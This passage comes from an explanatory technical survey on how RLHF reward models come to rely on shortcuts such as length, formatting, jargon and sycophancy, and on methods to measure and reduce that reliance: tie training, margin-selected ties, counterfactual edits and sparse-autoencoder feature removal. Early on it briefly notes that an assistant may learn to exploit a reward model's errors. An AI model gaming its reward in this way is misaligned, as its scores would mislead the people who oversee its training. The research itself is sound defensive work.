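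If this theory is right, shortcut errors are probably among the harmful ones. An assistant can easily write a long, mediocre answer, and a reward model that relies on length will score it above average. A random error on an odd response that the assistant would never write lowers accuracy just as much but does almost no damage. This is an inference from the theory, since Shang and colleagues did not separate errors by shortcut.

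Accuracy also doesn't measure how long a reward model remains useful as the assistant changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained assistants against language models that judge answers in writing, some trained as judges and others used off the shelf. When the judges reasoned before answering, the assistant with the trained judge reached a quality rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the assistant with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542 at the same step. The fall from 803 is consistent with the assistant learning to exploit the judge's errors, but the experiment does not identify the cause. When the judges answered directly, the assistant with the trained judge stayed ahead throughout. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from one judge's training, the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the best assistant.

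### What to report beside accuracy

The simplest addition to overall accuracy is accuracy by group. For length, a developer can report accuracy separately on aligned pairs, opposed pairs and pairs of similar length, as RM-Bench does for style. This doesn't require a large test set. If 150 of 1,000 pairs are shortcut-opposed, the standard error on that group is about 4 points, easily small enough to distinguish 40% accuracy from 80%. Opposed pairs also need more careful labels, because a wrong label there makes a model that relies on the shortcut look right.

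With several shortcuts or topics, the number of groups grows quickly. *Worst-group accuracy* summarizes their results as the lowest accuracy in any group. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example from toxic comment detection, with 16 groups defined by whether a comment is toxic and which of eight demographic identities it mentions. An ordinary classifier was right on 92.6% of comments overall but only 59.0% in its worst group. After they retrained its final layer on balanced groups, overall accuracy fell to 91.0% and worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8%.

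Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several noisy measurements, so it is too low on average unless every group has a reasonable number of pairs. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups and each group has 50 test pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 71% on average. Worst-group accuracy can also miss a shortcut if nobody thought to group the test pairs by it. Splitting a test set by length would not have revealed the stray marker in the Skywork data.

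A developer can also report reward margins on ties. Accuracy can't be measured on two equally good answers, but if one is longer, the margin between them shows how much the model rewards length. The units of reward are arbitrary, so it makes sense to compare that margin with the one between a right answer and a wrong one. The two wrong answers about Schrödinger's cat make the same mistake, yet the longer one scored 0.19 higher, while getting the physics right raised the score by 0.01.

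## Ties as a test and a correction

For most preference pairs, nobody knows how large the reward margin should be. For a tie, it should be zero, because a reward model that judged only quality would give two equally good responses the same score. Any margin on a tie must therefore come from something other than quality. In the earlier table, the tie has a margin of 0 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B, so a reader can tell the two models apart without knowing how either weighs quality.

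Ties are marginal pairs no matter how the model scores them. The most useful ties are those with large reward margins, which a search for small margins would miss.

### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

A tie has no chosen response, so the sign of its margin depends on which response the researcher lists first. Squaring the margin removes the sign. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore measure reliance by the mean squared margin over a set of $n$ ties, which they call *counterfactual energy*:

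$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2$$

Suppose the two responses in each of three ties differ only in length, and the longer response's score minus the shorter one's is 1.5, −0.5 and 0.1. The mean squared margin is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 0.84, and its square root gives a typical margin of about 0.9. The plain average is 0.37, so the model favors longer responses overall. If a model strongly favored length on half the prompts and brevity on the other half, the plain average would be close to zero, but the mean square would still be large.

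Doubling every reward quadruples the mean squared margin without changing which response scores higher in any pair. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* avoids this dependence on scale by comparing the spread among correct answers with their gap to incorrect ones. It uses this comparison because an assistant in reinforcement learning should gain more from becoming correct than from settling on one favored correct answer. But correct answers such as "red" and "green" differ in many small ways, so a large difference in reward between them doesn't show which shortcut is responsible. If tied answers differ only in length, a large difference in reward does show that length is responsible, but such ties provide no information about sycophancy.

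### Training on coin tosses

Ties can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Moya and colleagues, whose paper explains how preference training produces this reliance, propose *tie training*, which mixes ties into the ordinary training pairs. They build each tie so that the quality features match and the shortcut features differ, then label the winner by coin toss. They train on the ties with the usual loss.

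If the shorter response always won, the model would learn to favor brevity. With a coin toss, nothing about the responses predicts the label, and the average loss on a tie with margin $m$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(m) + \ln \sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.693, when both responses get the same score. It rises as the scores move apart, to 1.127 at a margin of 2 and 2.018 at a margin of 4.

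Another option is to label the pair as a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds "tie" as a third outcome in the preference formula, and training on a tie also shrinks the absolute margin. This requires a new loss, whereas the coin toss works with the existing one.

### Why only the shortcut weights shrink

The two responses in an exact tie have the same quality features, so the tie's margin and loss depend only on the shortcut weights. Ties therefore add curvature (how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value) only along the shortcut directions. The effect resembles a penalty on large weights that applies only to the shortcut weights.

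The earlier formula for one quality feature and one shortcut shows the size of the effect. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture and $s^2$ the average squared shortcut difference within the ties. Solving Moya and colleagues' equations for the mixture gives

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1 + k - \rho^2}, \qquad k = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,s^2.$$

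Ties only increase the denominator, so the shortcut's weight moves toward zero, without ever changing sign, as the number of ties grows or the responses within tied pairs differ more in the shortcut.

In the earlier case where length influenced the judges, the length weight was 0.27 and the quality weight 1.07. If ties make up 30% of the data and $s^2 = 5$, these become 0.07 and 1.17. The quality weight rises because the length weight captures less of the effect of quality. A model without length as an input would have a quality weight of 1.2.

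These judges did favor longer responses, so training on the ties overrides that preference. Someone has to decide that length shouldn't count, and the ties encode that decision in the training data.

### What the theorem guarantees

With several shortcuts, Moya and colleagues' Theorem 6.2 states that adding ties does not increase the model's total reliance on them. "Total" means the shortcut weights combined according to how much the shortcuts vary and overlap in the data. The theorem assumes small margins, exact ties and a further condition on how the quality and shortcut features interact, which rules out badly chosen ties. (With only one shortcut, the formula above gives the reduction without this condition.)

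Total reliance on shortcuts can fall while reliance on one of them rises. Suppose chosen responses tend to be longer and more heavily formatted, with an average difference of 0.3 in each feature, and the average product of the two differences is 0.6. If we ignore quality and set $\beta = 1$, both weights are 0.375 without ties. Adding ties that differ only in length, with $k = 2$, lowers the length weight to 0.09 but raises the formatting weight to 0.55, which makes the model easier to fool with formatting. Total reliance, measured as the average squared margin due to the shortcuts, still falls from 0.45 to 0.37, as the theorem requires.

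*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this kind of shift from one shortcut to another and argues that it can happen because reward models typically rely on several correlated shortcuts. It seems wise to build ties that vary every shortcut a developer suspects, and to test for other shortcuts afterward.

The theorem also covers changes after training in how a shortcut relates to quality. For a single shortcut and small margins, ties reduce the effect of any such change. For several shortcuts, the theorem guarantees only that the damage will be no greater than the worst an equally large change could have done to the model without ties. A particular change, such as a reversal of the formatting cue in the example, may still do more damage than it would have done without ties.

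### From linear models to hotels

In simulations with linear models, ties shrank the shortcut weights by about the predicted factor. They also moved the quality weights about 80% of the way toward their values in a model trained without the shortcut features. The overall size of the quality weights changed much less, so the ties did not simply shrink every weight. Both effects persisted with near-ties that had small random differences in quality.

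Tie training also helped neural networks, although the theory does not apply exactly to them. In the small network from the earlier experiment, accuracy was about 70 points higher on shortcut-aligned pairs than on shortcut-opposed ones. Making a quarter of the training pairs ties reduced the gap to about 45 points, but the network still relied heavily on the shortcut. Ties made little difference when the training set was small, because most errors then came from a lack of data.

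For the language-model test, Moya and colleagues generated hotel descriptions and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and useful amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, but these shortcut attributes did not affect quality. In the ties, two hotels were almost equally good, and one, chosen at random, got the most attractive shortcut attributes while the other got the least attractive. They also tried ties with weaker contrast, in which the shortcut attributes followed the small remaining difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

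| Training data | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut unrelated to quality | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With weak-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With strong-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Strong-contrast ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 22.5 points without lowering it on ordinary test pairs. The middle column is harder to interpret. A model that still relies somewhat on the shortcut should do worst when the shortcut is reversed, but the model with strong-contrast ties did worst when the shortcut was unrelated to quality. The 74.0% is also inconsistent with its breakdown by hotel position, since it is lower than the figures for both positions (74.5% and 77.8%).

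In a separate run, the researchers varied the share of ties. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% with no ties to 86.4% when half the pairs were ties. About half of this gain came from the first 10%, which suggests a few well-chosen ties might be enough.

### Choosing the ties with the largest margins

*Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, works out which ties to choose. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of the loss on a tie is

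$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where $m$ is the margin and $d$ is the list of differences in shortcut features between the two responses. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If the longer response scores higher, a step therefore lowers the length weight. The function $\tanh(m/2)$ sets the size of the step. It is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.10 at 0.2, 0.46 at 1 and 0.96 at 4. An ordinary pair has less influence on training as its positive margin grows, while a tie has more.

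Training on a tie therefore changes nothing on average if the model already scores both responses the same, although a single coin-toss label still adds noise by pushing the weights in a random direction. The scores may match because the model doesn't use the shortcut, the responses don't differ in it, or two shortcuts cancel out. The pairs that can correct a model are those in which people judge the responses nearly equal but the model scores them far apart.

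A tie with a large gradient may not reduce reliance on the shortcut, because the ordinary pairs pull the weights back toward it and the quality weights readjust as the shortcut weights change. A tie's *influence* is the predicted drop in reliance after these adjustments settle, when the tie is given a small weight in training. It equals the strength of the tie's push multiplied by how well the resulting change in the model's weights counteracts the existing reliance. Some ties have negative influence, which means they increase reliance.

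The researchers checked the formula in linear models by adding one tie at a time and retraining. It got the direction of the change right for 99.8% of ties, including every tie it predicted would increase reliance. If each tie has a small weight, the influences add up, so the best set of 500 ties is the 500 with the largest individual influences. With larger weights this is only approximate, because the effects of similar ties partly overlap.

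Calculating influence takes a lot of compute for a language model, and the exact calculation requires knowing the shortcut features. Margins are easier to calculate because they only require scoring the two responses. If shortcut differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the training data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m \tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 4 then has about 8 times the expected influence of a tie with a margin of 1, and about 31 times that of a tie with a margin of 0.5. The resulting rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, score all the candidate ties with it, and keep those with the largest absolute margins. The researchers then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

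### The hotel and emoji experiments

The main tests again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DPO, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In this version of the hotel task, each tie paired a hotel's description with a copy in which seven irrelevant details were replaced with another hotel's. For example, two descriptions of a Holiday Inn Express have the same price ($101), distance and star rating, but one gives the building's age as 19 years and lists 130 employees, while the other gives 41 years and 46 employees.

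The emoji task used real responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels. The safe response was always the preferred one. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that it usually had more of them than the unsafe response. To make a tie, they paired the safe response with the same text without emojis.

The table gives accuracy on test pairs with the shortcut reversed or unrelated to quality, and the mean squared margin on separate ties.

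| | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, unrelated | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, mean squared margin | 27.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Emojis, reversed | – | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, unrelated | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, mean squared margin | 20.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

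Choosing ties by margin worked much better than choosing them at random, and on hotels, using a quarter of the pool worked nearly as well as using all of it. Accuracy rose both on the reversed test and on the test where building age was unrelated to quality. A model that had simply learned to dislike new buildings would have gained only on the reversed test. The typical margin between two equally good hotels, calculated from the mean squared margin, fell from about 5.2 without ties to about 1.2 with 500 selected ties.

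The margin rule, which takes little compute, did about as well on hotels as an estimate of influence, and better on emojis. One further run used a larger model, Qwen3-4B. On the reversed hotel test, this model scored 62.6% with 500 selected ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones. On the reversed emoji test, it scored 71.1% and 63.4%, respectively. These figures are noisy because they come from a single run, and on hotels the model did worse with 400 selected ties than with 300.

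Removing a useful cue can lower accuracy on data like the training data. With the full pool, this accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on emojis, but it did not fall on hotels.

Accuracy and mean squared margin do not always improve together. When the researchers continued training the existing hotel model instead of starting again, adding all 2,000 ties raised its accuracy on the unrelated test to 86.9%, but also raised its mean squared margin from 27.4 to 32.8. The extra training may have enlarged all the margins, with those due to quality growing more than those due to the shortcut. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the model had stopped responding to the irrelevant details.

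### A forerunner with off-topic answers

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already trained reward models on ties that can be built without knowing what the shortcut is. They took two responses written for other prompts and labeled them a tie for the current one. If a user asks for a pasta recipe, an answer about taxes and an answer about bicycle repair are equally useless, however much they differ in length or format. They set the target probability for these pairs to 0.5, which gives the same average loss as choosing the winner at random, with less noise.

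They called these *neutral pairs* and combined them with pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one. For each prompt, they used its own two responses and two responses from each of two other prompts. These six responses make 15 pairs. One is the original pair, eight match an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and six are neutral.

Liu and colleagues then ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 from the target. This filter, an early form of selecting ties by margin, kept a neutral pair (target 0.5) only if the probability was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, which is equivalent to an absolute reward margin of at least about 0.85.

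The full method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the new reward model was used to train an assistant, the assistant's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the neutral pairs, the win rate was still 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31). Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to have come from the pairs with one on-topic response.

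Neutral pairs may be weak because a neural network can learn to ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in on-topic ones. The theorem on tie training doesn't cover these pairs, since two answers to different questions differ in content as well as style.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question. It also makes on-topic ties by taking a degraded answer and restoring the qualities it lost. The restored answer should be as good as the original but differ in style. If the restoration succeeds, these ties are closer to those in the theorem.

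### The difficulty of making a true tie

Deleting emojis leaves the content of an answer intact, but most other edits are more likely to change it. Moya and colleagues illustrate a tie by pairing a short hotel recommendation with one that adds a detailed list of amenities. Many travelers would find the list useful, so this may not be a tie. If the longer response in such pairs is usually better, random labels train the model to ignore part of what makes a response good.

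Other length corrections have had this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the lengths of training responses, or separating length from quality inside the reward model, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Ties that treat length as irrelevant on those prompts would probably cause similar failures.

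The simulations with near-ties suggest that small random differences in quality are less of a concern, but nobody has established how large they can be before they become a problem. The coin toss is meant for pairs that a researcher has built to be nearly equal. Whether to keep the slight preferences that raters report in ordinary data is a separate question.

Selecting by margin could also make mislabeled ties more common. If one response in a supposed tie is much better, a good model will give the pair a large margin, and the rule will select it. The hotel and emoji tasks avoided this because the researchers controlled every edit. In natural data, it would make sense to have people check the ties with the largest margins before training on them.

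To make this kind of tie, a developer also needs to know or guess the shortcut. That is realistic if users have already complained about, say, long-winded answers, but much less realistic for something like the stray formatting marker in the Skywork data.

All the language-model results for tie training and margin selection come from DPO. The theorem also covers linear reward models, and *Selective Tie Learning* tests a small neural one. There, 500 selected ties reduced the mean squared margin from 2.77 to 0.82, compared with 1.49 for random ties. This has not yet been tested on a large reward model. Since Deng and colleagues found that explicit and implicit margins were only weakly correlated, a developer should probably rank the ties with the reward model that needs correcting instead of reusing a ranking from DPO.

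## Changing one feature to see whether the reward margin moves

A reward margin of 0.1 can come from two nearly identical responses or from two large differences that nearly cancel. In the earlier example, correctness added 1.5 to the score of the chosen response and length added 1.4 to the score of the rejected one. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can shorten the rejected response to the length of the chosen one without changing what it says. The margin between nearly identical responses would barely move, while the margin in the earlier example would rise to 1.5.

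Researchers generally keep the prompt and one response fixed, change one surface property of the other response, and score it again. They record how far the margin moved and whether the order reversed. The edited text is often called a *counterfactual* because it represents what the response would have been if that property alone had been different.

### Shifts and reversals

Suppose removing the bullet points from a chosen response lowers its score by 0.6. Whether this changes which response in the pair scores higher depends on the original margin.

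| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of the judge's choice | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 60% → 45% | Reversed |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 73% → 60% | Same |
| 4.0 | 3.4 | 98% → 97% | Same |

The model relies on bullet points equally in all three pairs, but they decide which response wins only in the first. The share of pairs that an edit reverses therefore depends on both the size of the shift and how many pairs have small margins. If 10% of one model's pairs have margins between 0 and 0.6, and 40% of another's do, an edit that shifts the margin by 0.6 reverses four times as many pairs in the second model. The size of the shift depends on the scale of the rewards, so it makes sense to report both the shift and the share of pairs reversed.

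Measuring shifts in the margin also makes well-fitted pairs informative. Model A (1.0 × quality) and Model B (0.3 × quality + 0.8 × length) had margins of 2.0 and 2.2 on the pair whose chosen response was much better and much longer, too close to tell the models apart. If a researcher shortens the chosen response to the length of the rejected one without changing its quality, Model A's margin stays at 2.0 and Model B's falls to 0.6. Both models still score the chosen response higher, so a researcher who counted only reversals would miss the difference.

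### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually ask a language model to make the edits, and it tends to change more than they asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this by changing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. They added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. A review beginning "It wsa great" had a reward of −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite it so that it started with a consonant, and GPT-4o also fixed the typos. The reward rose to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by 2 points.

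*RATE* corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite to restore the original property. The new version started with "It" again but still had no typos, and its reward was also −5.6. *RATE* compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so the estimated effect of the vowel is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

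Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the response has the property. Typos probably satisfy the first assumption, since GPT-4o fixes them in either direction. Length is less likely to, because a language model may add examples when it lengthens an answer and drop caveats when it shortens one.

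On several leading reward models, the double rewrites showed a much smaller effect of length than comparing the average rewards of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. That is plausible for average rewards, since longer responses may also be better, but it doesn't explain the failures on pairs where the longer response is wrong.

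### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and made two versions of an answer to each, one with more of the feature. For example, a plain answer about the health effects of regular exercise mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the version with jargon uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference.

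The researchers tested four reward models that had all learned from version 0.2 of the Skywork dataset. On average, the models favored the version with more of the feature over 60% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features differed a great deal:

- The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs.
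- They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.
- They preferred the answer with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people.
- They preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with people on more than half.
- They preferred the sycophantic answer less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

A strong preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show a shortcut, since people may share it. Structure affects the models' choices most, yet it is the feature on which they disagree with people least. A model can also look unbiased and still disagree with people often. The models picked the answer with jargon less than half the time, but they disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently, one at the models' rate and one at people's, would disagree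 on about 49%, so the models' choices on these pairs predicted people's choices no better than chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with which response won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's, so the models favored the added features and people slightly disliked them. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the raters' leanings were mild. When only one response used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and for lists the figure was 65.5%. Training seems to have amplified these leanings, much as it did with length in the datasets Singhal and colleagues studied.

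The human labels are less reliable for some features than for others. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, so three judges voting at random would average 75%. Agreement was only 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. People apparently had only weak preferences on many of these pairs, so disagreeing with the majority on them is not much of an error. Agreement was higher on jargon (77.3%) and vagueness (85.7%), although the judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves.

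The same edits can produce training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and continued training on the edited pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 23 and 17 percentage points. It rose by about 4 points on structure and sycophancy, though with 100 pairs per feature neither rise is statistically significant. Because the feature appears only in the rejected response, a model can fit these pairs by learning to penalize the feature, a shortcut that ties labeled by coin toss prevent.

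### Giving sensitive pairs less weight

The Qwen3 reward models in the earlier RM-Bench table were baselines for DynaCF, a method from June 2026 in which Liu and colleagues use edits during training. They edit the chosen response in each pair by fixed rules, such as removing Markdown, cutting repeated sentences or toning down confident phrases. In mathematics and code, the edits must keep every number. Let $m$ be the pair's current reward margin and $m_1, \dots, m_K$ its margins after $K$ different edits. The pair's *sensitivity* is

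$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot (\text{share of edits with } m_k < 0),$$

and its ordinary loss is multiplied by the weight

$$w = \max(w_{\min},\; 1 - \gamma s).$$

The researchers set $\gamma = 1$ and $w_{\min} = 0.1$. Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.5, and two edits change it to 0.4 and −0.1. The average shift is 0.35, and half the edits make the margin negative. With $\mu = 0.5$, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the weight is 0.4. An average shift of 0.9 or more always gives the minimum weight.

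Giving less weight to the pairs that expose a shortcut helps limit it, because the chosen response in a sensitive pair usually has the shortcut feature and training on that pair strengthens the shortcut. In the earlier example with nine shortcut-aligned pairs for every opposed one, each aligned pair raised Model B's length weight by 0.20 and each opposed pair lowered it by 1.46. Cutting the longer response in an aligned pair to equal length shifts the margin by 1.6, so DynaCF would give that pair a weight of 0.1. Each step on it would then raise the length weight by only 0.02. The nine aligned pairs together would add 0.18, far less than the 1.46 that the opposed pair removes.

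This works because the rules shorten a chosen response only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one, so a pair whose better response is shorter loses no weight on account of length. But the formula counts every edit that leaves a negative margin, even if the margin was already negative. A shortcut-opposed pair that the model misorders may therefore lose weight after a harmless change in tone, even though it is one of the most useful pairs in the dataset.

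DynaCF raised accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on Easy pairs hardly changed, so the gain did not come from simply learning to prefer plainer answers. Qwen3-4B still scored 41 points lower on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. The extra scoring reduced training speed by about a tenth.

Accuracy depends heavily on when the scores are calculated. When Liu and colleagues calculated each pair's sensitivity once, before training, accuracy on Hard pairs was 38.5%, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. Calculating it once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and recalculating it increasingly often raised accuracy to 44.1%, 46.3% and 48.4%. A pair's sensitivity, like its margin, depends on the model and changes as the model trains. Before training, the model has not yet learned a shortcut, so its margins can't be used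 to identify which pairs will reinforce one.

Adding the edited pairs to the training data slightly lowered overall accuracy on RM-Bench, from 73.1% when the edits were used only for weighting to 72.6% or 71.8%, depending on how much the added pairs counted. Perhaps some of the edits damaged the responses.

### Changing the prompt instead

A researcher can also leave both responses alone and change the question. If the margin between two responses to a question about pasta reflects how well they answer it, the margin should shrink when the prompt is about tax law, because neither response is then useful. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using two datasets from its training. With other prompts swapped in, the margins still centered on their original values. The model's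 ranking of many of these pairs apparently depended little on the question.

They split each margin into a *prompt-free* part, which depends only on the two responses, and a *prompt-related* part, which is the remainder. If $\Delta r(x)$ is the margin with prompt $x$, the prompt-free part is the number $c$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - c)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Subtracting $c$ makes the margin average zero over the prompts, with more weight given to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses. Suppose the margin is 3 with the pair's own prompt, and 2 and 1 with two other prompts, all equally plausible. Then $c$ is 2, and only 1 of the original 3 points depends on the question.

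Mao and colleagues train first on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free part and leave the others for later. On a dataset they built so that the longer response won 80% of the time, this method favored pairs in which the shorter response won. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8% for a small model. With ordinary preference data, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 77% for RRM, the method that trains on off-topic answers.

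However, a large prompt-free part doesn't always indicate a shortcut. An answer that contradicts itself or gets the boiling point of water wrong is worse than a sound one under almost any prompt that could have produced it. Swapping prompts also doesn't reveal which property of the responses the model relies on, so it is most useful for finding pairs to examine further with edits.

### Changing features inside the model

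One can change the reward model's hidden representation of the text instead of editing the text itself. Sparse autoencoders make this easier because some of the features they find are simple to interpret. In one Llama model, for example, a feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features using 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They ranked each feature by how much more active it was on the Markdown version and how consistent that difference was across pairs. Most of the top features were in the first few layers. They then set the ten highest-ranked features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response, without retraining the model.

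Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by an average of 5.1 points on Easy pairs, as expected after removing a cue that had helped on Easy pairs and hurt on Hard ones. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell by only about 1 point. The procedure also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to rejected responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

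Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the raw hidden representation, but this cruder intervention failed. One Skywork model then scored 20.8% on Easy pairs, 54.0% on Normal and 81.5% on Hard. It had lost most of its ability to judge content and now strongly favored plainer answers. Intervening on features found in one model could also lower another model's accuracy. Zeroing the features found in the Skywork model raised Tulu's accuracy on Hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its accuracy on Easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall accuracy by 6.5 points.

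Sparse autoencoders also add error, because SteerRM replaces the original representation with the autoencoder's inexact reconstruction. In the layers the researchers used, reconstruction alone changed rewards by about 0.65 to 1.14 on average. The change cancels if it is the same for both responses, but otherwise it is large enough to reverse the ranking of many pairs with small margins.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) used sparse autoencoders to detect edits that reverse a model's preference. It reports that rewording responses while keeping their meaning could reverse a large share of the preferences that reward models had originally got right, often more than a third. The researchers searched for wordings that would do this, so the figure measures how often such a wording exists rather than how often an ordinary paraphrase causes a reversal. On one model, a classifier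 that used the autoencoder's features distinguished reworded pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, while one that used the raw representation was at chance (50.9%). The feature-based classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording, so it had partly learned patterns specific to one rewriter. Correcting the rewards with these features restored some of the reversed preferences, but usually made the model misorder some pairs it had ordered correctly before.

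Some biases are simple enough to remove without an autoencoder. Fein and colleagues computed the average difference in the final hidden representation between responses with and without a property, and removed that direction from every representation. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because the signal for agreeing with a mistaken user overlapped with the signal for agreeing with a correct one.

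### Where edits mislead

The most common problem is that an edit also changes the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives an example of added length in which the original sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends jogging for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. It has more information and more technical vocabulary, so a higher reward for it may not be due to length. Vagueness is even harder to isolate, since removing specific claims from an answer makes it less useful.

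Fein and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing each edited response with a wrong answer. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. A reader may reasonably prefer the short solution, but both versions should score higher than a wrong one. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer ones chose it less often, which suggests that efforts to remove length bias overcorrected. In another test, starting a correct answer with an expression of doubt reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average across five models. This result doesn't depend on whether people like hedging, because a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

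Edits can also produce unnatural text. If a rule deletes the headings and bullet points from a long answer, it may leave a run of disconnected fragments. The reward could then fall because the text is clumsy rather than because the formatting is missing. Rewriting twice makes both versions fluent, but it measures the feature's effect on text polished by a language model, which may differ from its effect on the responses people originally compared.

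Finally, an edit only tests a property that somebody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences, without a fixed list of features. The method tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scored response, which should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its reward.

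Both edits had the expected effect for between 38% and 48% of the trained model's proposals, depending on the models involved. The figure for GPT-4o, without this training, was 35% to 38%. If each edit had raised or lowered the reward at random, both would have had the expected effect 25% of the time. So the proposals contain information about the reward models, but more than half of these plausible explanations failed the test. A person who reads a marginal pair and guesses why the model misjudged it may not do much better.

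## Tracing a shortcut back to training pairs

Editing responses can show that a reward model relies on length, but not which training pairs caused this. The direct way to measure a pair's effect is to remove it, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for each of 75,000 pairs would take 75,000 training runs, so researchers instead estimate every pair's effect from a single trained model.

### Influence functions

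An *influence function* estimates how the loss on a chosen set of validation pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

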